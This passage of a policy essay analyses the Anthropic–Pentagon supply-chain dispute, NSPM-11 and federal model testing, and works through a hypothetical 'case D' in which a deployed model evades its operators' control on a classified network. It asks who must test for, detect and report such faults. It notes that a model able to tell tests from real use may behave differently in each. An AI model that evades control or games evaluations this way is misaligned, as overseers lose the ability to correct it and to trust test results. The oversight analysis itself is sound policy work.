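The two courts' readings of the supply chain statutes are easier to reconcile than their views of the Constitution, because the 2018 act does not use the word "adversary". The majority held that a company's actions matter under that act, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

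On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, since the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

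Until then, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. This restriction is narrower than what Hegseth announced. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

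### Who should set limits when no statute does

Neither ruling decided whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, and nobody disputes that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. The disagreement about who should set such limits began before the lawsuits and will continue after they end.

The department's best argument is democratic control. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces through accountable officers, but they do not choose Anthropic. A supplier's limits can also be hard to apply during an operation. An intelligence officer and a company lawyer may disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and suppliers may define it differently. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the department call it in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision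 gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and presented the limits as a judgment about the product. An engine maker can likewise refuse to sell an engine for a use it considers unsafe without claiming authority over air force operations. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

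A promise to make only "lawful" use of a model is also weaker than it sounds where Congress has passed no law. The main rule on autonomous weapons, for example, is Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. But a company's limits are no more permanent. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and a future chief executive could give up the rest.

The two limits need different solutions. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was largely about reliability, so the two sides could have agreed on tests that Claude would have to pass before being used that way. That objection should weaken as models improve. Its objection to mass surveillance was that privacy law has gaps, and a more reliable model would only make the surveillance more effective. Congress is the right body to close those gaps, and Senator Slotkin's bill would address both autonomous warfare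 and mass surveillance.

The government has the stronger claim to decide how its forces operate, and Anthropic has a strong claim to refuse a sale. The penalty for refusing matters most for safety. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it can enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. If a supplier wanted a contract term requiring an agency to suspend any model that had evaded its operators, the department might treat that as a power to deny it the use of its own system. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but many companies would not want to risk exclusion.

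### What the government asks of its suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns and "would never hold any veto power". His statement is evidence of how the other companies negotiated, but it does not establish what their contracts say. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department already reflected both in law and policy. Amodei, who runs a rival company, told his staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater".

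How much such a term adds depends on its wording. If it only requires the department to follow its policies, the requirement changes whenever the department revises them, whereas a term that fixes today's policy as the standard keeps that standard in place for the length of the contract.

NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, went further than the "any lawful use" term. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as the government's answer to who controls a system once it is in use, one of the two questions in the Anthropic dispute.

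There are good reasons for such a rule. A pilot should not lose a navigation system because of a billing dispute, and a remote off switch at a company's headquarters would be an obvious target for foreign spies. But the rule would also stop the developer from disabling the model from outside in case D, where the agency's own attempts to shut it off have failed. The agency could still invite the developer's engineers in to help. It is also unclear whether the rule covers refusals that a company trains into its model, such as a refusal to help make a biological weapon.

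As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. An agency head can make exceptions lasting up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions concern which suppliers an agency may use, not which safety practices it must follow. Breaking Defense noted that they could cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using.

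The public text requires much less of suppliers on safety. It does not oblige them to share their test results, report faults they discover later or help investigate a malfunction. Agencies can add these duties to their contracts, and a careful official probably would.

### The government as tester

The federal government also tests companies' models, which could reveal a fault in a model before an agency installs it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The president added a second system a month later in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

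Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement. It gives no role to outside safety auditors.

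Officials reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August and planned to meet the leading developers about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Officials did not publish the framework, and in October Conner still could not determine which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Critics doubt that the system is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) points out that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" federal ban in June on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These episodes are good evidence that the government can restrict a company's model without a licensing statute, but they do not show that anyone tests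 for the fault in case D.

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". An agency could use a model's score to judge how much damage the model could do if it escaped control, but not how likely it was to try. The unpublished framework may include other tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial models as a significant choice. The NSA has staff with security clearances and deep knowledge of hacking, so it is well qualified to run a secret cyber benchmark. But it is also a customer for models that are good at hacking, so it has a reason to value the capability it is supposed to treat as a danger.

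The order does not require a review of models that the government itself runs. The review framework is for developers who plan to release a model, and an agency that retrains a model for its own network may never release it. The order also directs officials to strengthen the cyber defense of national security systems, but protecting a network from intruders does not involve checking how a model inside it behaves. A government laboratory could ask the NSA to run the benchmark on its model, and the order would not stop the NSA from agreeing.

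### Case D in three versions

The supplier's remaining duties depend heavily on who trained the model the agency uses. In all three versions below, the model is part of a national security system because it is on a classified network, so the civilian precautions for federal agencies do not apply.

| Version | Developer's remaining duties | Agency's duties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model under contract | State-law duties for the public model, including a safety framework and incident reports | NSPM-11's general requirements for reliability, control and testing | The developer may never learn what happened on the network |
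| Version retrained for the network | The same if the developer retrains it, with secrecy limits; possibly none for the new version if somebody else does | The same | Each side may assume that the other tested the final version |
| Model trained by a government laboratory | Almost certainly none under state law | The same, plus the laboratory's own rules | Nobody outside the government has a safety duty |

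#### A commercial model under contract

The state laws give a government agency some protection against loss of control before a model is delivered. SB 53 requires large developers to address this risk in their public frameworks, and tests done for the public product could well reveal that a model tends to evade control. The EU AI Act's duties on model providers can help an army in the same way.

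After delivery, a developer may be unable to see how its model is used. The evidence about Claude in the California case is the best public description of such an arrangement. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or its main contractor and then cannot access, alter or shut it down, see what officials type into it, or enforce its usage terms by technical means. In court, this was strong evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage the military. In case D, the engineers who know the model best would be unable to notice the problem for the same reason.

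The limits Anthropic fought for would not solve this either, because they concerned what officials do with Claude, while the model in case D misbehaves during permitted work.

The agency therefore has to find the fault itself. Before the department approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies evaluate it. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. The model does not change after that, so the results stay relevant for longer than they would for software updated weekly. But officials may give the model tools or tasks that the tests did not include, and a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in each.

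No published rule requires the agency to tell the developer if it discovers that the model is evading control. A developer that discovers the same fault in its public product may have to report it to California under SB 53, but not to warn customers. The contract could require both the agency's notice and the customer warning, which would be valuable because the same model may be running in banks and hospitals.

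#### A version retrained for the classified network

A developer that makes a special government version of its model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, keeps its duties as a frontier developer, subject to SB 53's redaction and contract clauses. In the California case, Claude Gov came with less monitoring than the commercial model. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The scores may help the agency catch an employee who misuses the model, but they would not necessarily reveal a model that misbehaves when given an innocent request.

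If a defense contractor retrains a frontier model, the state laws may not cover the result. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations of computing power. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations and the retraining took 1 percent of that, the contractor used about 3 × 10^24 operations and probably does not become a frontier developer, even if its changes caused a fault. The original developer did not make those changes and may not know about them. The EU's guidelines on modified models leave a similar gap.

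An agency that does the retraining has no duties under the state laws, only NSPM-11's general ones. The memorandum also directs agencies to start exchanging models across their networks. This could spread a faulty model as well as a well-tested one, so an agency that discovers a problem needs to warn the others. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but its public text doesn't otherwise use the term. The classified annex or the later guidance may set out a procedure.

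The simplest remedy is a contract term that names who must test the final version of the model for attempts to evade control and requires a new test after each retraining. The agency could keep the results classified. Without such a term, the developer can reasonably say that it tested the original model, while the agency relies on those results even though the model has since changed.

#### A model trained by a government laboratory

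NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally when security or mission reasons make commercial products unsuitable. It also directs the energy secretary to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, a program that draws on the Energy Department's laboratories. If one of these laboratories trained a frontier model from scratch, there might be no commercial supplier to regulate.

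The state laws almost certainly do not apply to a federal laboratory. The EU AI Act can treat a public authority as a provider, but a European defense laboratory could still fall outside the Act if it never put its model on the market or if the military exclusion applied.

Private companies and universities run most of the American laboratories under contract, so a company that trained a frontier model at one could be a "person" under both state laws. But in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court held that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even one run by a private contractor, unless Congress clearly allows it. A contractor could probably use that ruling to avoid the state laws for work at the laboratory. It would have a much weaker argument if it trained the model in its own data center and also sold it to the public.

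The laboratory might be better able than a commercial supplier to prevent the accident. Its staff would have designed the training, could inspect every part of the model and would have clearance to monitor it in use. They could act on a problem without negotiating with another organization. But they would work for the same government that wanted the model, and no company would have a legal duty or a commercial reason to look for faults.

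Outsiders would then depend on the government's own reporting. An intelligence agency has to inform the congressional intelligence committees of significant failures, and an employee with a serious concern can go to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within. Either route could bring in somebody from outside the project, but only if a person first notices what the model is doing. No published rule requires an independent team to check for this.
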